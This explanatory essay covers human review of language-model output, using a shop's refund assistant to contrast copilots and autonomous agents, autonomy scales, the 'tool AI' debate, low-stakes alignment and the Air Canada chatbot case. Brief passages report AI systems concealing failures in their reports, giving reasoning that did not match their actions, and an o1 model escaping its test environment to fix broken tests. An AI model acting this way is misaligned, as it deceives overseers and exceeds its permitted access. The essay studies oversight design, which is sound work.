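# Human review of language model output in low-stakes uses, and the difference between copilots and autonomous agents

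## Why people check what language models write

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on a large body of writing until it can continue a passage with plausible next words. By continuing text this way, it can reply to a customer's complaint, summarize a contract, or write computer code from a description of a task. Millions of people use such output at work, and in many offices someone reads it before anyone sends or uses it. This reading is called human review, and it takes up some of the time that the model saves.

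An online shop might receive 10,000 refund requests a month by email. A language model assistant reads each email, the order record and the shop's refund rules, then drafts a reply that grants the refund, refuses it or asks for more detail. At first, an employee reads every draft and sends it, rewrites it or discards it. A bad draft might promise a refund on a sale item that the rules exclude, or refuse one to a customer whose parcel arrived broken. Either mistake costs the shop little, and a second email usually corrects it. This deployment is low-stakes, meaning that any single error costs little and someone can correct it, though many errors together may be expensive. Each percentage point in the error rate means 100 wrong replies a month.

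### Why the errors are hard to spot

Readers tend to treat good prose as a sign of care. This habit misleads them with a language model, which produces fluent sentences by the same process whether or not they are true. *Application card*, a notice from the code-hosting company GitHub about its own AI tools, defines a "hallucination" as output that sounds plausible but is factually wrong, unsupported by the material supplied, or entirely invented. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. A refund reply that gives the return window as 60 days instead of 30 reads as well as a correct one, so an employee will notice the error only by looking up the rule.

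Models also make more errors on some tasks than on others. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "capability unpredictability" for abilities that nobody programmed or anticipated, that work unreliably and that fail in unfamiliar ways. GitHub, for example, says the quality of its agent's code in a given programming language depends on how much training material existed in that language and how varied it was. People can usually trust a colleague who handles hard cases to handle easy ones, but this isn't necessarily true of a model. An employee who has read two hundred good replies about late parcels has therefore learned rather little about how well the model will answer questions about gift vouchers.

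Models also do not reliably flag their own mistakes. Chat services warn users that the system can be wrong and that they should check important information, but the same warning applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users find the wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues also point to research in which AI systems produced reports that concealed failures and gave reasoning that did not match what had driven their actions. If a model reliably flagged its errors, the shop's employees could review only the flagged drafts.

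### What review is for

People check what language models write to catch mistakes, but they also have other reasons. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons why a lawmaker might want a person involved in an automated decision, including protecting people's dignity, slowing a system down and preserving jobs. They complain that policymakers rarely state which reason they have in mind. For everyday uses of language models, four reasons matter most.

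The first reason people check what language models write is to correct errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a person had reviewed the case. MIDAS was not a language model and its stakes were high. The cases that reached a reviewer may also have differed from the others, so the gap between the two figures does not measure what review achieved. But even with a reviewer, the agency produced many escaped errors, meaning wrong outputs that take effect after passing review or without undergoing it.

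People also supply context. A model works from its training and its input, and the fact that decides a case may be in neither. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is usually reasonable, but a physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions will adjust the estimate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which studies agents that operate a web browser, lists the user's context, preferences and expertise among the things oversight adds beyond fixing errors. At the shop, an employee who has heard that the warehouse sent out a faulty batch of kettles will grant refunds that the written rules refuse. A draft refusing those refunds is right on the information supplied, and a more capable model would not do better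 without knowing about the faulty batch.

People also check output so that someone is accountable for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for events beyond their control. In 2017, for example, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died, after a new navigation system had let control of the steering pass between stations without the crew's knowledge. The notice showing which station had control was in type too small for either helmsman to register. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. An employee who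 must approve a refund reply every eight seconds is in a similar position, though the stakes are much lower.

The last reason to check outputs is to learn how the system behaves. Early in a deployment, nobody knows which emails it will get wrong, and each draft that an employee rewrites is evidence. OpenAI advises developers to plan for human intervention in the early stages, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a person should approve outputs for now, and many expected to loosen that control later. One, from the energy industry, wanted people "always" involved at the start, with their involvement reduced step by step as confidence grew. The need to check outputs for this reason shrinks as evidence accumulates, but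 the need for someone to be accountable to an angry customer remains.

A review may serve one of these purposes while failing another. Suppose an employee approves four hundred drafts in a day, barely reading the last hundred. The shop has a name attached to every reply but has caught few errors. Both automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong) and approval fatigue (the decline in attention after many similar requests for approval) contribute to this pattern. A supervisor who studies two hundred sent replies at the end of the month learns a lot about the assistant but is too late to stop any of those mistakes. If employees fix each draft without keeping a record, customers get correct replies but the shop learns nothing. An outside contractor can compare a draft with the refund rules but won't know about the kettles. Crootof and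 colleagues suspect that many people now in such positions are stand-ins, whose presence shows that someone has done something about the risk, whether or not the risk has changed.

### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for these arrangements describe a person's position relative to a "loop". The idea of a loop comes from control engineering, where a machine measures a condition, acts on it and measures again.

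When a human is in the loop, a person must decide on each output or action before it takes effect. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, gives the example of a doctor who consults an AI system about an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis. The shop employee who presses "send" is also in the loop.

When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, adaptive cruise control manages a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead while the driver keeps a foot near the brake.

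A human over the loop sets the goals and limits and reviews results in bulk. Someone who programs the heating in autumn and checks the bill in January has this role. So does a shop manager who caps automatic refunds at a fixed sum and reviews complaint figures every month.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a good test for whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. Engineers have long graded machines by level of autonomy, but this test only requires knowing whether the output still takes effect if the person does nothing. A person who must act before the output takes effect is a "gate" and is in the loop. A "switch" is on the loop, able to redirect a process that continues without them. If the refund assistant holds each draft until an employee approves it, the employee is a gate. If it sends each draft after ten minutes unless an employee objects, the employee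 is a switch. The screen might look almost identical in both cases and the employee might read just as carefully, but on a day when everyone is ill, only the second system would send the drafts.

The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. PDPC treats it as another name for "on the loop". Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate the two and warn that people over the loop see individual harm late. Baum and Laux count both setting limits in advance and periodically reading logs as being on the loop. Separate terms are more useful for a shop, because a manager who reads monthly figures cannot stop a reply before it goes out.

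Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop also depends on which process one means. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, points out that a driver using cruise control is on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance, but in the loop if the process is driving the car, which includes steering and deciding when to switch the system on. Naming the decision removes the ambiguity. For example, an employee can be in the loop for paying out money and on the loop for replies that only ask for an order number.

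Part of the confusion is historical. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields that gave the person different jobs. In aviation, the job was to prevent harm when automation failed. The wording was in use in aerospace by 1965, when M.J. Pedelty's review of artificial intelligence for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without, as DiNapoli recounts. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the job was to authorize force. The 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted weapons by whether they fired only on a human command, fired while supervised by an operator who could override them (a human "on the loop"), or fired without any human input. Human Rights Watch (2013), which had published that report with a Harvard law clinic, used "fully autonomous" for the last group and also for weapons whose supervision was so limited that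 the operator was on the loop only in name. In machine learning, the job was mostly to teach. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* describes people who label data or review outputs while a model is being trained, evaluated or used.

All three senses apply in the refund inbox, where the same employee stops bad replies, authorizes payments and, if the shop keeps the corrections, supplies material for improving the assistant. The phrase doesn't specify how well the person must do the job. DiNapoli thinks this omission is serious enough that the US Department of Defense should drop the phrase. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a routine approval provides no oversight at all. That is true of catching errors but probably not of every purpose of review, since even a routine approval leaves a record of who let the reply through.

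### How "copilot" and "agent" became product names

On June 29, 2021, GitHub (2021) announced a test version of GitHub Copilot, calling it an "AI pair programmer" after the practice of two programmers working at one screen. GitHub had spent a year building it with OpenAI, and Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that a small group of testers was using it to get code suggestions inside their editing software. A year later GitHub opened it to all individual programmers for $10 a month. According to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022), the tool suggested the next line as the programmer typed, and sometimes a whole method. The name suited the product because the programmer stayed in command. In general use, a copilot is now any system that proposes drafts, answers or actions and lets a person decide whether to use each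 one.

The term "agent" followed as models became able to use other software to carry out a series of steps. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and excludes simple chatbots. An autonomous agent carries out steps towards a goal without a person deciding on each one. The two names now overlap. GitHub sells, under the Copilot brand, both an agent that takes an assigned task, writes the code and submits it as a proposed change, and a command-line tool that asks for the user's consent before it modifies a file. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent. The shop could buy its assistant as a copilot that drafts replies for an employee, or as an agent that sends the replies and pays the refunds, and both could use the same model.

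## Telling a system that suggests from a system that acts

Suppose four suppliers each offer the shop a refund assistant built on the same model. All four products read the customer's email, look up the order and write a reply. They differ in what happens next:

- The draft-box version puts its reply in a box beside the email. An employee who likes the reply copies it into a message, sends it and pays any refund by hand.
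- The click version shows the reply above a button. When an employee clicks, the software sends the reply and pays the refund.
- The countdown version shows the reply for ten minutes, then sends it and pays the refund unless an employee has stopped it.
- The log version sends and pays at once, and keeps a record that employees can read.

Any of these suppliers might call its product a copilot, and any might call it an agent.

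### What vendors mean by the words

Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* describes much the same routine for Copilot and agents. The user sets the direction, the AI drafts or analyzes, and the user reviews and approves the result before using it. In Microsoft's examples, "Copilot or agents" write recurring status reports, and people check them before sharing them. Agents have more freedom with routine actions such as sending reminders, where people monitor the outcomes "as needed". The word "agent" therefore covers both systems whose every output a person checks and systems whose outputs perhaps nobody reads.

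Microsoft would rather have users decide task by task, based on whether the task follows the same pattern each time, what happens if the output is wrong, how easily a person would spot a mistake, and how much speed matters. If a task is too urgent for anyone to review the output, Microsoft suggests that a person might be better off doing it. Microsoft holds users responsible for the result whichever product they use.

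The companies that build the models don't agree on a definition either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition with one from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. OpenAI's is based on independence from the user, and Anthropic's on whether the model directs its own steps and chooses its own tools. Neither definition includes whether anyone checks the output. If the log version always follows the same fixed routine (read, look up, write, send), it is an agent by OpenAI's definition and probably not by Anthropic's. A model that decides which records to search and then leaves a draft in a box clearly meets Anthropic's definition.

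Users share this confusion. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people working with agents were unsure of their role. Some were wrong about when they had to take over. Others hesitated to give an instruction because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go with it, a habit the researchers called "prompt gambling".

### Four tests

A buyer learns more by asking how the system behaves than what it is called. Four questions cover most of what matters for review.

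A system only suggests if nothing outside the draft changes before a person decides. A draft is text that has no effect until someone uses it. Sending an email, paying a refund and editing a customer's record are changes outside the draft, and smaller ones are easy to miss. If the draft-box version marks each email "answered" as soon as it writes a reply, an employee who discards the draft may never see that email again. Typing a customer's address into a courier's website also counts as a change because it discloses the address, whereas reading the shop's own order record changes nothing.

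For longer tasks, a whole branch, which is a separate line of versions of a project, can serve as the draft. GitHub's cloud agent takes an assigned programming task and returns finished code. It works in a temporary computing environment that GitHub destroys after the session, and it can write only to its own branch, not to the main one. Because a proposed change can set off a project's automated routines, GitHub holds those routines until someone with the right to edit the project approves them.

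The distinction should rest on what the system is able to do, since a model may not follow its instructions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts how OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. A shop that doesn't want its assistant to pay refunds should withhold access to the payment system, because an instruction not to make payments is a much weaker safeguard.

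Baum and Laux distinguish a gate from a switch by asking what happens if the person does nothing. On a Sunday, when about 330 refund requests arrive and nobody is at work, the draft-box and click versions leave the customers waiting, while the countdown and log versions send replies that nobody has reviewed. Both outcomes have drawbacks, but only the second lets errors reach customers. Even on a working day, the countdown version is just a log version with a delay while the only employee is at lunch.

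Whether a system suggests or acts depends partly on whether the person reviewing its output has the information, time and authority to refuse it. At 10,000 emails a month, the shop receives roughly 480 per working day, which gives a single employee one minute for each over eight hours. A minute may be enough if the order record and the relevant rule appear beside the draft, but it probably isn't if the employee has to look for them. A summary written by the assistant is a poor substitute, because if the assistant misread the order, the summary will repeat the error. If an employee needs a supervisor's consent to discard a draft, or loses points on a speed target by rewriting one, approving it becomes easier than refusing.

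Looking at the software can't answer this third question. Two shops could install the same click version, one with three trained employees and the other with a single temporary worker, and only the first would have someone who can really refuse. Where the reviewer can't refuse, the click version behaves much like the log version.

A single approval can cover one action or a whole task, even within the same product. By default, GitHub's command-line tool uses a permission prompt, which requests consent to one specific action, but a user can also approve a particular kind of action, or all actions, in advance. In the tool's "autopilot" mode, the user typically grants full permission so that the agent can finish the task without stopping to ask.

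An employee handling refund replies might approve one reply, press a "send all" button above fifty drafts, or approve a rule that grants every refund under a fixed sum for a late parcel. A useful test is whether the output existed when the employee approved it. Someone who clicks "send all" could in principle have read the fifty drafts. Approving the rule is a policy decision, perhaps a sensible one, but the employee cannot have reviewed replies that the model had not yet written.

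Three of the tests can be answered from the design of the four versions:

| Version | What changes before a person decides | If nobody does anything | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft box | Nothing, provided the email stays in the queue | The customer waits | One reply |
| Click | Nothing | The customer waits | One reply, or a batch if there is a "send all" button |
| Countdown | Nothing for ten minutes; then the reply and any refund go out | The reply goes out | Nobody approves single replies; one objection stops one reply |
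| Log | Every reply and refund goes out | The reply goes out | The decision to switch the system on covers every later reply |

### Scales of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Their report set out ten levels for dividing the work between operator and computer. Later writers usually print a shortened version of the original three-page table, along these lines:

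| Level | What the computer does | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Draft box |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Click |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Log |
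| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | |

The log version would move to level 7 if it sent the manager a summary every evening.

A scale devised for underwater robots also works well for a refund inbox, but it gives a single rating to finding information, choosing an action and carrying it out, although a designer can automate each to a different degree. Sheridan, who helped devise the scale, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. That year he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating the degree of automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding on an action, and carrying it out.

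All four refund assistants automate the first three functions almost completely. They fetch the order, compare it with the rules and choose whether to grant the refund. They differ only in the fourth function, which is why an employee using the draft-box version can hold the final decision and still depend heavily on the machine. With a fifth product, an employee could read the email and choose "refund" or "refuse" from a menu, and the software would then write and send the reply on its own. The ten-level scale has no obvious place for this product, because it would automate most of the action but very little of the decision.

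Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built their scale around the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without the user's involvement. To show that this can vary while everything else stays fixed, they imagine one agent with one set of tools and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then describe how it would work at five levels:

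- The user as operator plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code.
- The user as collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over at any time.
- The user as consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can ask for changes but may be unable to take direct control.
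- The user as approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent to a consequential action.
- The user as observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and can do nothing else.

The draft-box version makes the employee an operator, and Feng and colleagues say the "copilot" metaphor suits that level. The log version makes the employee an observer. The click and countdown versions are harder to place. An operator's agent must wait for a request or an approval before it acts, and the click version does, but it has also chosen the outcome and needs only confirmation, which is how Feng and colleagues describe an agent with an approver. The employee seems better described as an operator if they can freely rewrite the draft, but is an approver if the only buttons are "send" and "discard". The countdown version falls between approver and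 observer, because nobody has to approve a reply but the employee can stop a single one, which an observer cannot do.

The scale is awkward here partly because it measures who plans the work as well as who consents to it, and a refund reply needs hardly any planning. The collaborator and consultant levels are more useful for a week-long programming task than for a two-paragraph email.

### Where the line falls

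People who use these scales can still disagree about how to tell a system that suggests from one that acts. Some say a system acts if the software carries out the action and only suggests if a person does. Others see a spectrum with no threshold. A third group says the difference depends on the permissions an organization grants, regardless of what the model can do. Two hard cases help in choosing between these views. In one, an employee uses the draft-box version and sends every draft without reading it. In the other, a coding agent works alone for hours, and a programmer reviews the finished work before merging it into the main project.

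The execution threshold is simple, and anyone can check it. Under this threshold, the unread drafts are suggestions because a person sent each one, even though the model decided what every customer was told. The coding agent counts as an acting system because it ran commands and edited files by itself, although none of its code has reached the main project. Both classifications are defensible, but they don't help much in deciding whether review is taking place. The threshold works better when applied to one action at a time, so that the coding agent's edits count as actions and its proposed merge counts as a suggestion.

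Even then, execution may be the wrong place for the threshold. It separates the draft-box version from the click version, although the employee reads the same text and makes the same decision in both. The larger change, and the one that matters more for planning a review process than whose software sends the reply, is between the click version (level 5 on the ten-level scale) and the countdown version (level 6), where a reply can reach a customer without anyone's attention.

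Defenders of a spectrum can point out that real systems differ in many small ways. Lassiter and Bent build on earlier work that measures "agenticness", the degree to which a system has five features people associate with agents: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and consistency over time. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Microsoft Copilot as an example of the operator level, GitHub's Copilot agent as an example of the consultant level and the coding agent Devin as an example of the approver level. The name "Copilot" therefore spanned three of their five levels, from operator to consultant.

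A single position on a spectrum can't show that the coding agent has almost complete freedom on its branch and none at the merge. It also can't account for the employee who sends drafts unread. In practice that employee has moved from operator towards observer, but Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what the designers intended, and the design hasn't changed. They recognize the danger of unread approvals at the approver level, where they ask how to keep users engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", but they leave the question open.

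In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade AI systems separately on what they can do and how much autonomy they are allowed. They argue that organizations already make this distinction with their staff, since an employee may be able to do a task alone and still need approval first. The five capability levels run from recognizing patterns to running an entire operation. The five autonomy levels describe the person's part, and are nicknamed "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

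Their procedure starts by assessing capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy worth considering. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the potential impact, whether anyone can reverse the system's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, they step down a level and ask again. A system that is too risky even at the lowest level needs a redesign. ExxonMobil applied the method to a data engineering agent, rated its capability as high, and chose a lower level of autonomy for it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels.

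On this scale, the draft-box version is at the second level, where the system gives advice and people do everything else. The click version is at the third, where the system acts under supervision. The countdown version might also be at the third level, which permits actions without explicit approval if the damage can be limited, such as by quickly sending the customer a correction. The log version is at the fourth, where people set goals and limits but don't approve individual actions.

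This account fits coding agents well. Zheng and colleagues rate advanced coding agents near the top for capability. They also observe that people can undo a change saved in version control, but not a command sent to an industrial chemical process. That is a good reason to let a coding agent act under supervision. GitHub's command-line tool also supports their view. A user can switch it from requiring approval for every action to requiring none without changing the model, which shows that the line between suggesting and acting is not a property of the model.

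Both ways of separating permission from capability have trouble with how the two are connected. Zheng and colleagues limit permission by capability, so a system with little ability to reason gets the lowest level of autonomy. But an automatic out-of-office reply has no ability to reason, and offices have let such replies go out unattended for decades because they do one harmless thing. Feng and colleagues allow for this case by noting that a less capable agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Their difficulty is with measurement. To find an agent's level, they would run it on test tasks without help, then add more and more human involvement until it succeeds often enough. That procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which is a kind of capability, but they define autonomy by how much human involvement the agent's designers build in.

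They also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and surroundings, and would lapse if any of them changed. A shop can follow the same rule without a certificate. If someone connects the draft-box version to the payment system to save employees typing, the shop has a different system and should put it through the four tests again.

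Permissions are least informative when people send a system's drafts unread. The system is only permitted to advise, but an employee who sends everything has given it more authority than the shop granted, and this won't appear in any record of permissions. Zheng and colleagues note that advice can indirectly make human decisions worse, but their scale has no level for a person who has stopped deciding. For everyday use, then, the most workable approach is to write down the permission for each type of action and use the third test to check separately whether the people responsible for approving actions are reviewing them first.

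### The "tool AI" debate

The proposal to build AI that only advises predates today's products, and its first critics raised many of the same problems. In a 2012 critique, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of highly advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A reader reposted this objection for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

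Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one for the user to follow, alter or ignore. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from what follows in nearly all existing software, and so could choose to display the result. Even Watson, the IBM system that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with their scores and let someone else give the answer.

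He was thinking about systems far more capable than a refund assistant. He argued that a tool has no goal that it could advance by deceiving its user, so a very powerful AI in "tool mode" could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. He accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, which is the kind of ordinary mistake that review is meant to catch.

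Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that a system may need to gather new data before it can score its options, and that gathering data is itself an action. He answered that a tool could work with the data it had and explain what else it would like to collect and why. He expected that, over time, people could let it skip human review of particular kinds of request, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

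Readers soon questioned how far the second step could be relied on. One pointed out that agents were already common, such as a robot that cleans the living room and scripts that check servers and send emails when something is wrong. Another jokingly wrote a few lines of mock code for a tool with the goal "peace on earth" that displayed a prompt to press Enter to achieve it. A program like this, which displays an action and waits for one keystroke, is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but its safety depends entirely on what the person does before pressing the key.

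A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, said he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. In his experience, automation naturally progressed from question-answerer to tool to agent. He added that learning to do this without causing damage had taken him years and many errors, and that he still got surprises.

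Gwern Branwen turned this tendency into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He wrote that people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about a route. He argues that competition favors agents because they supply the result itself and avoid the delay of waiting for a person. He also argues that the ability to act makes a system better at working things out. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to spend on a problem or which experiment to run next will often learn more from the same effort than one that must take its data as given. A medical trial that can stop early when the answer is clear has the same advantage over one of fixed length.

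Branwen offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can perform better where acting helps. But the proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a shop in its first month with a refund assistant has no grounds for assuming that. An agent that pays a refund when it should have asked a question does worse than a tool that merely suggested paying it. Since the proof only shows how good an agent could become, a buyer still needs to know how well a particular agent performs now.

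Branwen also argued that advice can affect the world even when the tool takes no action itself. So many drivers follow Google Maps and similar services that the recommendations change the traffic, and sometimes make it worse. He called these drivers "appendages" of the tool. A commenter on Karnofsky's post had made a related point, that people who follow long and complicated plans without understanding them may bring about something they never chose. An employee who sends every draft without reading it is a small example of both problems. Branwen expected such cases to become more common as people trusted their tools more and checked them less.

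The website If Anyone Builds It has since restated the case more strongly. It argues that companies make AI agentic because users want it and it makes business sense, and that engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, since training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. If that is right, Karnofsky's second step offers less protection than he hoped, because a system might act where its designers meant it only to display information. That would be a reason to enforce permissions by withholding access, as in the first test.

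Today's products partly support both Karnofsky and Branwen. GitHub's command-line tool works out a command, shows it to the user and waits for permission, which is the separation of steps Karnofsky described. He was right that even a capable system can run this way. Branwen was right that products would move toward acting on their own. The Copilot of 2021 suggested the next line of code, and products under the same name now complete whole tasks, sometimes with the permission prompts switched off. But GitHub's cloud agent still cannot write to a project's main branch. It acts freely where its work is easy to discard, and a person reviews the result before it reaches the main branch, so each approval covers far more than a line of code. One company's choices don't establish a general rule, but the refund inbox could follow the same pattern. The assistant would be free to look up orders, check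 stock and rewrite its own drafts, but it would wait for a person to click before any money left the shop.

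## Judging what an error costs and who answers for it

Whether the refund assistant should wait for a person to approve its replies depends on the consequences of a mistake. Most mistakes in a refund inbox look trivial one at a time, but that alone doesn't make the deployment low-stakes. The shop also has to consider whether anyone can correct an error, who bears the loss until then, how many replies go out, and whether the same error recurs across customers.

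### What makes a use low-stakes

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the shop will pay the $5 postage on a return, when under its rules the customer pays. The shop either loses $5 or has an employee spend a few minutes withdrawing the offer and apologizing. A more serious error might be a reply that includes another customer's name and home address, because the shop can't undo the disclosure. The shop therefore needs to estimate the average cost of an error, to calculate whether review is worthwhile, and separately the cost of the worst error the system could plausibly make with the access it has.

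Someone has to notice an error before it can be reversed. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, one customer may complain and have the money by evening, while another gives up. The second refusal would be just as easy to reverse, but nobody will reverse it. Customers who receive too much money also seldom report the error.

Wrongly granting a refund costs the shop money, while wrongly refusing one costs the customer. Since the shop also decides how much to spend on review, it has a reason to look harder for refunds it should have refused. If it counted only its own losses, it could conclude that an assistant that refuses too often was saving it money.

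In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". People then care about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano wanted to isolate one part of a harder problem, which is giving a system the right objective. If no small number of decisions can do serious harm, developers can concentrate on that part and let the system make mistakes and learn from them.

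The refund inbox seems to fit this definition. If one reply in a hundred wrongly promises free postage, at $5 each, the shop loses $500 on a month's 10,000 replies. But if the promise comes from an out-of-date line in the refund rules that the assistant reads, it appears in every reply. Each mistake still costs $5, and a small number of them still wouldn't matter, but the shop loses $50,000 that month.

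Christiano's formal version of the definition includes a condition for this case. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before the developers can retrain the system on its errors, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep total losses, compared with a system that behaves as people want, within some fixed multiple of ρk√T. Because of the square root, a hundredfold increase in decisions allows only a tenfold increase in losses, so the average loss per decision has to shrink as the system learns. Christiano says the limit is meaningful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake.

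A shop that buys its assistant can't usually retrain the model, but correcting the rule has the same effect. If an employee spots the postage promise after one day, about 330 replies have gone out and cost the shop roughly $1,650. If nobody checks until the end of the month, the loss is $50,000. If nobody ever checks, the shop loses that much every month, and its total loss grows in proportion to T instead of the square root of T. So the stakes depend on how quickly someone finds a repeated error as well as on what each instance costs. An error this widespread is easy to find, since an employee who knows the postage rule could catch it by reading a single reply.

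The definition doesn't specify whose losses count. Christiano writes about what "we" care about, which suits a discussion of humanity's interests, but a shop that applied the test only to its own accounts would leave out the losses of customers who gave up. He also didn't think that low-stakes decisions made a system safe. He warned that even a world in which every big change happens slowly could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". A refund assistant that gave customers slightly less every week would be a very small example.

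A scoring sheet is another way to judge stakes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how far people supervise it, whether anyone can undo its actions, and its "blast radius", or the scale of the harm it could do. The framework averages the scores, but a 3 on any dimension puts the system in the high-risk tier. This prevents low scores elsewhere from offsetting a serious risk, which is sensible when the risk is that nobody can undo the damage.

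The sheet is probably too strict for small deployments. Liu and colleagues give the top score for blast radius to anything public-facing. An assistant that writes to customers might land in the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation, even if an employee approves every reply. Few shops would pay for that to prevent $5 postage mistakes. The sheet also has no entry for who bears the cost of an error, which mattered in three recent cases where a mistake looked small.

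### A bereavement fare

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot said people who had already traveled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which said the policy did not cover claims made after a trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the lower fare within a week, and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't refund the difference.

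Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and mostly won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

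Moffatt bore the cost for fifteen months before the ruling required the airline to pay it. The award doesn't include the time Air Canada's staff spent on the correspondence and the hearing, which may well have cost more than the refund. It also doesn't show how many other travelers read the same answer and never complained.

The case is better evidence about responsibility than about language models. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may have been an older kind of program that returned prewritten answers. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, but still treats the case as a reminder that companies are liable for what their AI tools do.

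An employee who approved every chatbot reply could have caught the mistake, but only by knowing the fare rules, and customers would have had to wait for their answers. The airline's bereavement policy was the same for everyone, so it would have taken less work to ask the chatbot about it several times before launch and compare the answers with the web page. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt also telephoned an Air Canada representative, who said that the fare would be about C$380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the representative said anything about claims after travel. Involving an employee in this way can't work as a review if the employee never sees what the chatbot wrote.

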